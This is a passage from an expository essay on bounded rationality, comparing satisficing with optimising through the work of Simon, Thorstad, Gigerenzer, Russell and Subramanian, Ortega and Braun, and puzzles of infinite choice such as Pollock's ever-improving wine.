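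Another way out would be to show that optimising at any level above a certain point leads to the same act, which the agent can then perform. According to Thorstad's summary, Philippe Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000) found that such a solution exists only if the agent's procedure returns the same act whatever the state of the world, which is a very restrictive condition. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement would have to put away the same sum regardless of her income, her health or the interest rate. It is usually irrational to ignore such evidence, so convergence doesn't solve the optimiser's problem in most cases. Mongin's main aim was to question whether optimising is enough to make an agent rational.

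Thorstad proposes to judge an act separately from the deliberation that led to it, and both separately from the choice of how to deliberate. An act is rational if no other act has a higher expected utility. A way of deliberating is rational if no other way has a higher expected utility, after allowing for the effort it takes. The same test applies to choosing a way of deliberating. These judgements can differ. In his example, a traveller looks for the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room six miles away and books a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Thorstad considers the booking irrational, even though her method may have been the best one to use.

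On this view the regress is harmless, because whether a room is the best one to book doesn't depend on how the traveller chose it. She also faces problems only at the levels where she can deliberate, probably the first few. Thorstad suggests that the rational response to a twelfth-order problem may be to do nothing.

Simon, by contrast, called behaviour procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation", so a sensible method would make the booking rational too. Thorstad objects with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so even a good policy about when to check will let some mistakes through. If a good policy made its results rational, 10 cents would be a rational answer. But people who see their mistake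 in tasks like this usually withdraw the answer rather than defend it as the product of a sensible policy.

Thorstad's proposal explains how an act can be rational without endless deliberation. It is less useful to the traveller while she is deciding whether to look at one more hotel. The rule that she should stop if stopping has the highest expected utility helps her only if she can estimate that utility. Simon's followers could accept Thorstad's standard for judging her choice afterwards and still say that she needs a different standard for making it.

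### The effort of checking

*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013) argues that an agent can't confirm, even afterwards, that it stopped at the right point. The paper counts the effort of finding a plan as part of the solution. Suppose a general has one colonel who would produce a brilliant plan in three days and another who would produce a riskier one in three hours. The general would prefer the first plan if both were ready, but should pick the second colonel when time is short.

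Hansson and Mayer then ask whether any agent can guarantee the best solution in this wider sense. Their example of an agent with limited resources is a robot that has eight hours to deliver the mail in an office building. In a large enough building, proving that a route is the best would take longer than the working day.

If an agent has unlimited resources but still prefers to use less of them, it can't check that its solution is the best without making it worse, because the effort of checking counts against it. To find the shortest route, for example, it must examine every step on that route. If it examines anything else, it does worse than a solver that went straight to the route. But if it examines nothing else, it can't know that there was no shorter route.

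An agent that can't guarantee the best result can still improve its average one. Suppose there are two roads to a town, each equally likely to take 10 or 20 hours, and finding out about one of them takes an hour. The best possible result is a 10-hour journey, which happens only if the agent sets off without checking and picks a fast road. An agent that checks needs at least 11 hours. But if it checks one road and takes the other whenever the first is slow, it averages 13.5 hours including the check, compared with 15 hours if it doesn't check.

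Hansson and Mayer draw the same conclusion and recommend programs that estimate probabilities and maximise expected utility, taking into account the resources used in computing. Although their title includes the word "satisficing", they hold that search should end when the gain no longer justifies the resources used. Their argument supports Simon only on the narrower point that an agent can never verify that its stopping point is the best one.

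### How more search can mislead

So far the only drawback of further search has been the resources it uses. But an agent usually has to estimate the value of what it finds, and then more search can lead to a worse choice even if it uses no resources. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.85. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the highest, which tends to be the one with the largest upward error. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

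If the agent has to take one of the three, it will be disappointed but no worse off. The curse makes the agent worse off when there is a better option whose value it knows. Suppose the agent can also have a safe option worth 0.5, and takes one of the others only if it looks better than the safe one. The table shows what happens as the agent examines more of the worthless options.

| Worthless options examined | Apparent value of the best one | Chance of giving up the safe option | Average value obtained |
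|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 98% | 0.01 |

Without any search, the agent would have had 0.5. This seems to conflict with the principle that free information can't make an agent worse off on average. Defenders of the principle reply that the agent has misread its information. A Bayesian would combine each estimate with prior beliefs about how such values are spread, and so shrink high estimates towards the average before comparing them. If the true values and the errors both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, she should halve each estimate. On average, the best-looking of three options will then have an estimate of 1.20 before the correction and 0.60 after it, which matches its average true value, and the corrected estimates remain right on average however many options she examines.

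This works only if the prior is reliable. In the table, the options do not vary, so the right correction is to shrink every estimate to 0. An agent that assumed a spread of 1 and halved its estimates would still give up the safe option 40% of the time after examining three options, and 82% after examining ten.

The agent can sometimes learn the right correction from the estimates. If ten estimates vary no more than their errors alone would explain, the true values are probably close together. Artinger and colleagues mention a statistical method based on this idea, the Stein estimator, which pulls a group of estimates towards a common value. For three or more quantities, its average squared error is lower than that of the unadjusted estimates. The agent needs several comparable options to do this, and it must know how large its errors are. In a one-off decision, or when conditions keep changing,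 it has to rely on its prior.

An aspiration level doesn't solve this problem either. A satisficer that relied on the same estimates and accepted any option with an estimated value above 0.6 would accept 27% of the worthless options it examined, and if it kept looking, it would eventually take one. The curse is a reason to search less or to discount high estimates more heavily, whichever stopping rule the agent uses.

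### Simple rules in practice

Even when nobody can calculate the best strategy, researchers can compare strategies by their results. Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a strategy ecologically rational to the extent that it suits its environment, judged by measures such as profit or predictive accuracy. They have found that simple rules, including many that use aspiration levels, often do as well as much more complex methods.

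Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, studied sellers in much the same position as Simon's house seller. For 15 months from December 2010, they recorded the asking prices of two BMW models on Europe's largest online market for used cars. They matched cars on 27 attributes to compare the prices of nearly identical ones. They analysed pricing strategies for 16,356 cars at 628 dealers, following each car from its first day on offer to its last. They also interviewed 55 dealers.

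Most dealers started well above the lowest price for matching cars and came down in steps. About half (51%) lowered the price at fixed intervals, 24 days on average, until the car sold. Another 27% waited 47 days before the first cut and less time before each later one. Cuts made up 97% of price changes, and the average change was a 3.4% reduction. Dealers waited about 3% less time for each additional competitor in the region. This makes sense if a dealer with more rivals to observe finds out sooner that a price is too high.

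Artinger and Gigerenzer estimate that the dealers made an average profit of 18%, and that they would have made 7% by following an economic model of the same market. In that model, which Hal Varian published in 1980, some buyers know every price and take the cheapest car while others do not. A seller's best strategy is then to set prices at random within a range. The model correctly predicted how average prices and their spread changed with the number of cars on offer, but following it was apparently a poor strategy for an individual dealer.

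The profit figures are rough because Artinger and Gigerenzer treated the last asking price as the sale price and inferred the most that buyers would pay from the highest of these prices. They did not compare the dealers with pricing software that adjusts to demand, which would have been a stronger competitor. They report that 97% of dealers used an aspiration level, but this includes the 19% who set one price and never changed it. A region's number of dealers, population density and income together explained only about 3% of the variation in how long dealers waited. The study is good evidence that dealers price cars roughly as Simon described, but weaker evidence that they could not have done better.

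In another field test, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim (2008) compared a standard statistical model with a rule that marketing managers use to predict which customers will buy again. The managers assume that a customer who has bought nothing for a certain number of days is gone. On purchase records from three industries, their rule predicted new cases at least as well as the model, although the researchers had set out to show that the model was better.

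Investors can also follow a simple rule, dividing their money equally among the available assets. The economist Harry Markowitz developed a method for calculating the best balance of risk and return, but used the equal split for his own retirement savings. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared the equal split with Markowitz's method and a range of later refinements. With ten years of data, none of these consistently beat the equal split. Markowitz's method would need about 250 years of data to do so with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that the equal split isn't satisficing, because it involves neither search nor an aspiration level. Its success therefore supports the use of simple rules, but supports Simon's case for satisficing only indirectly.

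These results have a common statistical explanation. A prediction can be wrong because the rule behind it is too crude, which statisticians call bias, or because the rule was tuned to accidents of a particular sample, which they call variance. Complex rules usually have less bias and more variance. With 25 assets, Markowitz's method must estimate 25 average returns, 25 measures of risk and 300 relationships between pairs of assets, and errors in any of these affect the result. The equal split estimates nothing, so it has no variance.

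A simple rule may not even have much bias. Suppose the right way to compare two options is to add up three yes-or-no clues with weights of 5, 2 and 1. The two weaker clues together can't outweigh the strongest, so whenever the options differ on the strongest clue, a rule that looks only at that clue gives the same answer as the full sum. Özgür Şimşek (2013) tested how common such situations are in 51 datasets, on subjects from house prices to professors' salaries. In half of them, a rule that decided on the first clue to distinguish two options agreed with a weighted sum in 90% of comparisons.

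In a later study of 63 datasets, Şimşek and Marcus Buckmann (2015) found that the advantage of simple rules disappeared as the sample grew. An agent with a lot of reliable experience of a stable environment therefore has less reason to rely on such rules than a car dealer does.

Artinger and colleagues argue that an agent cannot calculate the best balance between bias and variance under uncertainty, because it would need to know the process that generates the data. But the agent can estimate how well each rule performs by testing it on cases that it did not use to tune the rule, as they themselves recommend. These tests assume that the future will resemble the past, and if the agent tries many rules on little data, the optimiser's curse will inflate the winner's score. Even so, an agent that adopts the rule with the best results is maximising again, because it is looking for the best rule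 to follow in all its decisions instead of calculating the best stopping point for each one.

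## Choosing the best program instead of the best act

Bounded optimality judges an agent's whole program instead of its individual acts, which extends the search for a good rule to everything the agent does. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian formalised the idea in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995).

They argue that a standard of rationality should be one that some agent can meet. A perfectly rational chess player would always find the best move before its clock ran out, which no program on an ordinary computer can do. A program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. Requiring the program to think the best possible amount about each move doesn't help much, because working out which lines are worth searching also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move. In any one position,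 the best deliberation is whatever leads straight to the right move, and no program can manage that in every position.

A designer chooses a program, which then produces moves in thousands of positions she will never see. At least one of the programs her machine can run must give the best overall results. If she installs it, she has no reason to replace it when it blunders, because any change that would have prevented the blunder would lose at least as much elsewhere, on average.

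### The definition

In symbols, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), where l can be any program in L_M

M is the machine, with its particular speed and memory, and L_M is the set of all programs it can run. E is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. "Argmax" means the l with the highest V, and l* is that program.

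The formula has no separate penalty for computation. If a chess program takes too long to choose a move, it loses on time, and V already includes the loss. The utility function describes what the designer wants. The program doesn't have to contain it or do anything that looks like reasoning.

A best program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. For a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits, and Russell and Subramanian had not identified which of these programs plays the best chess.

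Which program is best depends heavily on E. If E contained a single chess position, the best program would print the right move without analysis and be useless in any other position. A program needs a general method only if it will face a wide range of situations.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian work out a simpler case in full. A machine sorts letters into bins by reading their addresses. It must deal with each letter before the next arrives, and the arrival time isn't known in advance. It has several neural networks for reading addresses, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer of the most accurate network that has finished, or rejects the current letter if none has.

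Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A fast network takes two seconds and is right 60% of the time, while a slow one takes five seconds and is right 90% of the time. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, and any other result is worth 0.

- The fast network alone finishes in time for 80% of letters, so its average value is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
- The slow network alone finishes in time for 50% of letters, and averages 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
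- Running the fast network and then the slow one gives the fast answer for 50% of letters and the slow answer for 30%. The average is 0.30 + 0.27 = 0.57.

The third program is the best, but it does worse than the second on some letters. If the next letter arrives after six seconds, the slow network alone would have finished, whereas the third program has only the fast network's answer. This happens with a fifth of all letters. The machine can't tell in advance which letters these will be, so the designer has no reason to change the program.

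If the arrival time of the next letter were known exactly, the machine would need only the most accurate network that could finish in time. Running several networks is useful here only because the deadline is uncertain.

In a simulation, Russell and Subramanian gave the machine 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network, because a real sorting system of the time used only one. Both did best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence achieved about 7% more utility per second on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

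Even if the networks always run in order of accuracy, there are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences. Russell and Subramanian's method needs only on the order of a million steps to find the best one, because it builds long sequences out of the best shorter ones.

### Ignoring constant factors

For most tasks, nobody can prove that a program is the very best, because a rival might save a single instruction somewhere. Computer scientists avoid this problem when they compare sorting algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do the same with *asymptotic* bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there are a constant k and a level of difficulty n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every difficulty n above n₀,

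V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

kM is the same machine made k times faster, and V* is a program's lowest value across all environments of difficulty n. So on hard enough problems, the result that l guarantees on the faster machine is at least as good as what any rival guarantees on the original machine.

The same speedup k must work however hard the problems become. A route planner that checks every possible order of stops fails this test, because better methods gain a larger advantage over it with every added stop, and no fixed speedup can make up for that. The definition allows k to be very large, though Russell and Subramanian say they would not be happy with a program whose k was enormous. Universal search, which tries all possible programs, has similar guarantees, but its constants are far too large for practical use.

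### Coping with an unknown deadline

Some programs must know at the start how long they have. A route planner might spend half its time constructing a route and half improving it. A dispatcher who doesn't know when the van will leave can run such a planner for one second, then start again with a time limit of two seconds, then four, then eight, always keeping the best route so far. Restarting wastes work, but it increases the time needed by at most a constant factor.

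Suppose the van leaves after T seconds, where T is at least 1. To do as well as someone who knew this in advance, the dispatcher must have completed a run with a budget of at least T. Let B be the first such budget. The budget before it, B/2, was less than T, so B is less than 2T. The total time for all the runs, including the last, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + B = 2B − 1 < 4T

A machine four times as fast therefore finishes all the runs before the van leaves, whatever T is. For T = 33, the runs take 127 seconds in total, or 3.85 times T. For T = 32, they take 63 seconds, just under twice T.

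Doubling is the best choice for this guarantee. If each budget is b times the one before, the same reasoning gives a factor of b²/(b − 1). This has its minimum of 4 at b = 2, and is 4.5 when b is 1.5 or 3.

Without a faster machine, the dispatcher gets at least as good a route as someone who knew the deadline could have found in a quarter of the time. The loss is small when extra running time brings diminishing returns. In Johnson and McGeoch's tests, for example, cutting the longest running time by about two-thirds lengthened the tour by 0.08 percentage points.

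Russell and Subramanian prove that a program built this way is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every pattern of uncertain deadlines, provided that it receives a signal when time is up. If there is no deadline but the result loses value with each second, the program also needs a stopping rule, so they give it an aspiration level equal to the quality that the best program for that rate of loss would reach. This makes it a satisficer, but somebody has to calculate the right level for each rate of loss.

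### Charging for information

The analysis so far requires the running time of each program on a particular machine. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, instead charge an agent for how far it departs from its default behaviour. Suppose an agent that doesn't think at all chooses option x with probability p₀(x). After some thought, its probability of choosing x becomes

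p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z

U(x) is the utility of x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The resource parameter β (beta) is how much thinking the agent can do. At β = 0, the agent keeps to its default behaviour, and as β increases without limit, the agent approaches an exact maximiser.

Among all possible ways of choosing, this one maximises expected utility minus an information cost:

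Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x))

The second sum is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much information it takes to get from one set of probabilities to another. Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm by assuming that rarer outcomes take more resources to bring about and that the resources used in successive steps add up.

By default, a diner goes to her usual restaurant 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, although the other is better by one unit of utility. At β = 1 she chooses the better restaurant 23% of the time, at β = 2.2 half the time, and at β = 5 about 94% of the time. At β = 2.2, choosing the better restaurant half the time has an expected utility of 0.50 and an information cost of 0.23, for a net value of 0.27. Choosing it every time would have a utility of 1 but an information cost of 1.05, for a net value of −0.05, which is worse than the 0.10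 she gets from her default with no information cost.

Ortega and Braun also show that β works much like the number of options an agent draws at random before taking the best. In both cases, extra resources make the agent more likely to choose the best option, with diminishing returns.

Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, suggest that relative entropy may measure the minimum resources any procedure needs to reach a decision. The resources actually used may be far greater. Whether any tour of the Korean bars is shorter than Helsgaun's is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains at most one bit of information, but finding it took 44 years of processor time. Ortega and Braun leave the connection with running time and memory to future work. Their theory therefore seems better suited to agents that can take in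 or remember only a limited amount of information than to agents that are short of computing power.

Information limits matter especially to an agent that is still learning about its environment. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, survey learning methods that deliberately aim at a sub-optimal target because it takes fewer bits to learn. Instead of learning exactly how its environment works, the agent learns a simplified model that values each action nearly correctly. Its total expected shortfall from the best behaviour is then at most

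√(Γ K R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D

The agent acts for K episodes of H steps each. D is the tolerance, a limit on the model's expected squared error, R(D) is the number of bits needed to learn a model that accurate, and Γ is a constant. A larger tolerance reduces the first term, because the agent has less to learn, but increases the second, which is the loss from acting on a cruder model. The first term grows with the square root of K and the second in proportion to K. An agent with few episodes can therefore accept a crude model, while one with many should aim for greater accuracy.

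### When one sample is enough

Psychologists use a version of bounded optimality, called resource-rational analysis, to explain how people think. They include mental effort as a penalty in a person's utility function, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes. They can then work out which mental procedure would be best and compare it with what people do.

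Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) apply this in *One and Done?* to choices between two actions, only one of which is right. They assume that a person imagines possible outcomes one at a time, with likelier outcomes coming to mind more often, and takes the action that is right in most of them. Earlier experiments suggested that people imagine only one or a few outcomes, which looks careless. Vul and colleagues ask how many outcomes it is best to imagine if time spent on one decision leaves less for others.

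The table uses their assumptions for a person who takes five seconds to act and one second to imagine each outcome. A right choice earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. The probability that the better action is right is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across decisions.

| Outcomes imagined | Chance of being right | Decisions per minute | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12 | 0 |
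| 1 | 66.7% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 6 | 2.6 |

With unlimited thought, the person would be right 75% of the time, so imagining one outcome gives two-thirds of the possible improvement. Vul and colleagues found that imagining one outcome is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as imagining. If mistakes carry no penalty, it is best to imagine either one outcome or none whenever acting takes less than 25 times as long.

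They also predicted that people would think more when more was at stake. Across 25 earlier experiments, the number of samples people seemed to use rose with the stakes, with a correlation of 0.61. This fits the theory, but people might try harder for more money without using close to the best number of samples. The theory also assumes that another decision is always waiting and that outcomes come to mind with the right probabilities, though getting those probabilities right may be the hardest part of the problem.

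### Who finds the best program?

A bounded-optimal agent doesn't face the regress of deciding how to decide, because it just runs its program. Bounded optimality is also consistent with Thorstad's point that a good method sometimes produces a bad act. When the mail sorter puts a letter in the wrong bin, it has made a mistake, even if no better program exists.

But someone or something still has to find the program. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, two proponents of resource-rational analysis, reply that people don't have to, because evolution has already found good ways of making most decisions. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examined this reply in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*. They defined the task evolution would have to perform as finding, for a given set of situations and possible actions, a decision procedure whose average result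 meets a chosen standard and whose resource use stays within a chosen limit.

They proved that this task is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. Random search faces the same limits, so they apply to evolution too. A program that checks every option and takes the best is short and easy to find, but it takes far too long to run. Looking for the best program instead moves the hard work from running the program to designing it.

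This result doesn't favour Simon's followers either. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich and colleagues prove the same for a mind equipped with simple rules of the kind Gigerenzer studies, even if its choices only have to be good enough on average. They conclude that guaranteeing even minimal rationality this way would take astronomical resources.

Defenders of bounded optimality can reply that NP-hardness rules out only a method that is fast in every case. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet Helsgaun took two days to find the shortest walk between 81,998 bars. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" in some way that makes the search feasible, though they say this is not yet an explanation. A designer can also restrict the search to a simple class of programs, as with the mail sorter, at the risk of excluding much better ones.

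Another reply is that the search for a program happens once, while its benefits recur. At six letters a minute, a sorting machine handles over three million letters a year, so a 7% improvement could justify a lot of design work. The same goes for habits of thought, which people acquire through evolution, culture and learning, and use throughout their lives. This reply is much less help to someone facing a one-off decision.

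The designer can also settle for a near-optimal program. Russell and Subramanian consider a mail sorter that learns its networks from examples. If each network is within ε of the best for its running time, and the designer's estimate of each network's accuracy is within δ of the truth, the resulting program is within ε + 2δ of the best possible one. More examples reduce both margins, but the designer must decide when to stop collecting them, which is the same kind of decision the agent has avoided.

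Ortega and Braun try to avoid the regress by assuming that the agent can't reason about its own limits. The agent searches at random until its resources run out, and only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off between utility and resource use. This works as a description of the agent, but it doesn't help a designer decide how many resources to provide.

The designer and the agent are harder to separate when the agent can rewrite its own program. In Russell and Subramanian's analysis, learning takes place outside the agent and uses none of its time. They expect that a learning agent with too small a program would have no stable best configuration and would have to rewrite itself as it became obsolete. The definition of bounded optimality still applies, because a program that searches for improvements to itself is one of the programs the machine can run, and the time it spends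 searching counts against it. The best of these programs would, on average, stop searching at the right moment, but it might be unable to establish that it was the best.

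## Settling for enough when more is free, or when there is no best

The views described so far allow an agent to stop optimising because it lacks time, knowledge or computing power. The most permissive view allows this even when the agent has enough of all three. The agent may know of a better option that it could take without giving anything up, or it may face an endless series of options, each better than the last.

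### Turning down something better

In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), the philosopher Michael Slote describes an office worker who has had a good lunch and isn't hungry. A refrigerator by his desk holds free snacks, and he would enjoy one. He leaves them alone because he is satisfied as he is. He isn't on a diet, too busy or worried about spoiling his dinner. Slote thinks declining the snack can be perfectly rational.

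Slote says the same of a house seller. As *Rationality Within Reason* recounts, the seller accepts the first offer he considers satisfactory, although he could wait a few days, at no cost or risk, to see whether a higher one comes in. Simon's seller took $16,000 because he had to decide before he saw the next offer, but a maximiser in the position of Slote's seller would wait.

David Schmidtz replies with a case where the seller receives two satisfactory offers at once, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000, and prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking $200,000 by saying it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too. Whatever makes the larger offer better is also a reason to accept it. The philosopher Philip Pettit had made the same point against Slote in 1984.

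Slote answers that a rational person doesn't need a reason for every choice. Someone may grab a blouse from the closet without being able to say why she took that one. Schmidtz agrees that she isn't irrational, but thinks her rational choice may have been not to spend time comparing blouses. If she had compared two, clearly preferred one and put on the other, her hurry would no longer explain the choice.

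Schmidtz also distrusts the intuition about the house. In a real housing market, a seller who turns down a good offer may not get another, which is why accepting it seems sensible. Slote can't remove that risk from the story and assume the intuition would survive. The snack is a better example for Slote because it involves no risk, though readers may suspect that the worker doesn't really want it.

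In the book, Slote adds that not needing something can itself be a reason to decline it, apart from how much one would enjoy it. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, argues that this is not a defence of satisficing, since an agent who aims at the best may also choose less because of a competing consideration. A satisficer in Tucker's sense rejects the better option because the good enough one already gives her what she really wants. Tucker finds that defenders of satisficing tend to justify only choosing less because of a competing consideration, while critics attack the satisficer's reason for rejecting the better option, so neither side answers the other.

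A maximiser could accept Slote's examples by counting moderation as part of utility. If the worker values restraint enough, the snack is worth no more to him than going without, so he hasn't turned down anything better. *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought* holds that satisficing without maximising can be rational if some reasons for acting don't involve maximising value of any sort. A promise might be such a reason. A seller who has promised her house to the first bidder may refuse a higher offer without thinking that anyone will be better off for it. But then the promise justifies her refusal, and would do so even if the first price were barely adequate.

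### Satisficing within a larger plan

Schmidtz defends satisficing as a way of pursuing one goal among several. Looking for a house takes time from a person's career, children and health, so someone who wants her life as a whole to go well may settle for a good enough house. She would also be unwise to move every time she found a slightly better one, because she would keep paying the costs of moving without staying anywhere long enough to enjoy the benefits.

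Schmidtz explains moderate ambitions in a similar way. Slote describes someone who wants to be a fine lawyer like her mother, but not the best lawyer she could be. Schmidtz suggests that this may leave her more time for other things, or give her a more concrete goal. She may also prefer a moderate life, in which case she is getting what she most wants.

In 1998 the philosopher Michael Byron likewise defended satisficing as a means to an agent's wider aims. *We Are Optimizers* reviews and rejects the arguments for satisficing as an end in itself. It then uses the methods of instrumental satisficing to describe a kind of optimising that isn't especially demanding.

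These accounts explain why people often settle for less than the best, but they do not support Slote's stronger claim. Schmidtz considers it irrational for the seller to prefer the smaller offer if an extra $10,000 would not harm any part of the seller's plans. This objection seems decisive for an agent whose utility function includes everything it cares about. Slote's view can apply only to agents with reasons that such a function leaves out.

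However, a larger plan doesn't always determine what to choose. Schmidtz borrows the philosopher Isaac Levi's example of a person torn between pacifism and patriotism. Each option may be best by one ideal and worst by the other, so there may be no best choice overall. An agent with only one goal can also lack a best choice.

### The wine that always improves

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of EverBetter Wine. The wine improves so fast that, whenever she drinks it, she would have done better to wait one more day.

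The value of drinking the wine on day n, v(n), is always less than v(n + 1), the value of drinking it a day later. No day is best, so an instruction to choose the best day can't be followed, just as an instruction to name the largest whole number can't.

She might instead compare today with tomorrow and wait if tomorrow is better. Suppose v(n) = 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so that the wine is worth 0.5 on the first day and 0.999 on the tenth. The wine will always be better tomorrow, so she always waits and never drinks it. She gets 0, which is less than she would have got by drinking it on any day.

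In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) give a case with a much worse result. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends one in Hell, where a day is as bad as a day in Heaven is good. At the end of each day in Hell, he can postpone Heaven and earn two more days there by spending another day in Hell. If he stops after a hundred deals, he has spent a hundred days in Hell and earned two hundred in Heaven, but if he accepts every deal, he stays in Hell forever.

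His mistake, according to Arntzenius and colleagues, is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. Similarly, waiting today gets the immortal tomorrow's wine only if she drinks it tomorrow. But allowing for this doesn't solve her problem. Suppose she can foresee correctly what she would do on every later day:

1. If she would drink on some later day, she should wait. If she never would, she should drink today.
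2. She would therefore drink on day 100, for example, only if she would not drink on any day after it.
3. But on day 101 she would also have no later drinking to look forward to, so she would drink then. This contradicts step 2, so she can't be someone who would drink on day 100, or on any other day.
4. If there is no day on which she would drink, she should drink today, which contradicts step 3.

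She cannot both forecast her own behaviour correctly and choose the better option every day. She can avoid this problem by committing herself in advance, perhaps by paying someone to open the bottle on a fixed date. Merely intending to open it on that date isn't enough, because when the date comes she will have the same reason to wait.

### Blaming the agent or the situation

Another case from Arntzenius and colleagues shows how much can depend on commitment. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. Above all, she wants to stay in the Garden of Eden, and God will expel her if she takes infinitely many. Her second priority is to get as much apple as possible. Whichever other pieces she takes, taking piece 1 gets her more apple and doesn't affect whether she is expelled. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

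Arntzenius and colleagues say Eve should reject this reasoning if she must choose all her pieces at once. The reasoning works for a finite number of separate choices because some combination must then be the best. That combination contains only the better items, since swapping a better item for a worse one would improve any other combination. With infinitely many pieces there may be no best combination, and Eve would do better to take none of the pieces than all of them.

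If she decides about one piece at a time, and is sure that no decision will affect the later ones, they accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. On their view, her choices are rational, and she loses the Garden because she can't bind herself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this way of excusing a decision rule has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

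### Less fanciful cases

Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Cliff Landesman with a realistic version of such puzzles, published in 1995. Suppose the trustees of a charitable trust have $1 million, must spend it all at once, and expect it to grow by 5% a year after inflation. If a dollar does the same amount of good whenever they spend it, waiting is always better. After 100 years they would have about $131 million, but if they wait forever they will help no one.

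Letting the trustees spend part of the fund doesn't produce a best plan either. They could pay out each year's growth of $50,000 and keep the original million. If they began a year later, they could pay out $52,500 a year, and the total paid out would overtake the first plan's after 21 years. A plan that started even later would eventually overtake both.

Real trustees can usually avoid the problem because something limits the benefit of waiting. If they had a 5% chance each year of losing the whole fund, its expected value would fall slightly each year, and they should spend it now. With a 2% chance, the expected value would still grow by 2.9% a year and the problem would remain.

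Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that much more ordinary plans also lack a best version. For example, an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is slightly better. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery is better than only delivering to the first. Delivering to the first and recharging is better still, but adding another useful task to the plan for the second office can make that plan better again. If the robot adopted only plans that no other plan could beat, it would almost never adopt one. Pollock proposes that agents keep improving an overall plan by adding small plans to it, without requiring the result to be optimal.

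If the robot has a fixed list of tasks and an eight-hour working day, though, the useful additions run out and some complete plan is the best. The robot may lack the computing power to find it, since even 300 small plans can be combined in about 10⁹⁰ ways. There is no best plan only if the improvements never run out, as with certain computing problems that have no fastest algorithm.

### What would count as a good enough choice?

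Schmidtz says that the immortal should simply pick a day. Drinking the wine at some point is clearly better than never drinking it. She might therefore decide to drink it by the end of the year, and then choose New Year's Eve as the best day within that limit. This explains why she should stop waiting, but it gives her no reason to prefer New Year's Eve to the following day. On this account, drinking the wine on the first day is also no less rational than waiting a year.

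A fixed aspiration level would rule out drinking the wine on the first day. The immortal could accept any day on which the wine is worth at least 0.9, and drink it on day 4, when it is worth about 0.94. But her preferences give her no reason to choose 0.9 over 0.99, which she could have by waiting until day 7. A level above 1 would be worse, because the wine never reaches it and she would wait forever. *Satisficing and Substantive Values (2014)* notes that an agent who can't reach an absolute threshold must, like a maximiser, do everything possible to improve the situation.

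A comparative standard requires the agent to make some reasonable percentage of the largest improvement she can. Strictly speaking, the immortal has no largest improvement. But she can measure from the least upper bound, the lowest number that the wine's value never exceeds, which here is 1. She can then accept any day when the wine's value is within a margin ε of that bound, although it never reaches the bound.

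Arntzenius and colleagues apply this idea to someone whom God lets choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life keeps rising but has an upper bound, she should pick a very long life, which brings her close to the bound. If each further century halves the remaining gap, she gets within 1% of the bound after about 660 years and within 0.1% after about 1,000.

This is the most useful of the proposed standards, because it limits how much the agent can lose by stopping. Someone who asks for 1,000 years gives up at most 0.1% of the value any lifespan could have. But if extra years are free, a smaller margin is always better, so there is no best margin ε either. The agent also has to know the upper bound on value, and it can't tell from shrinking gains whether one exists.

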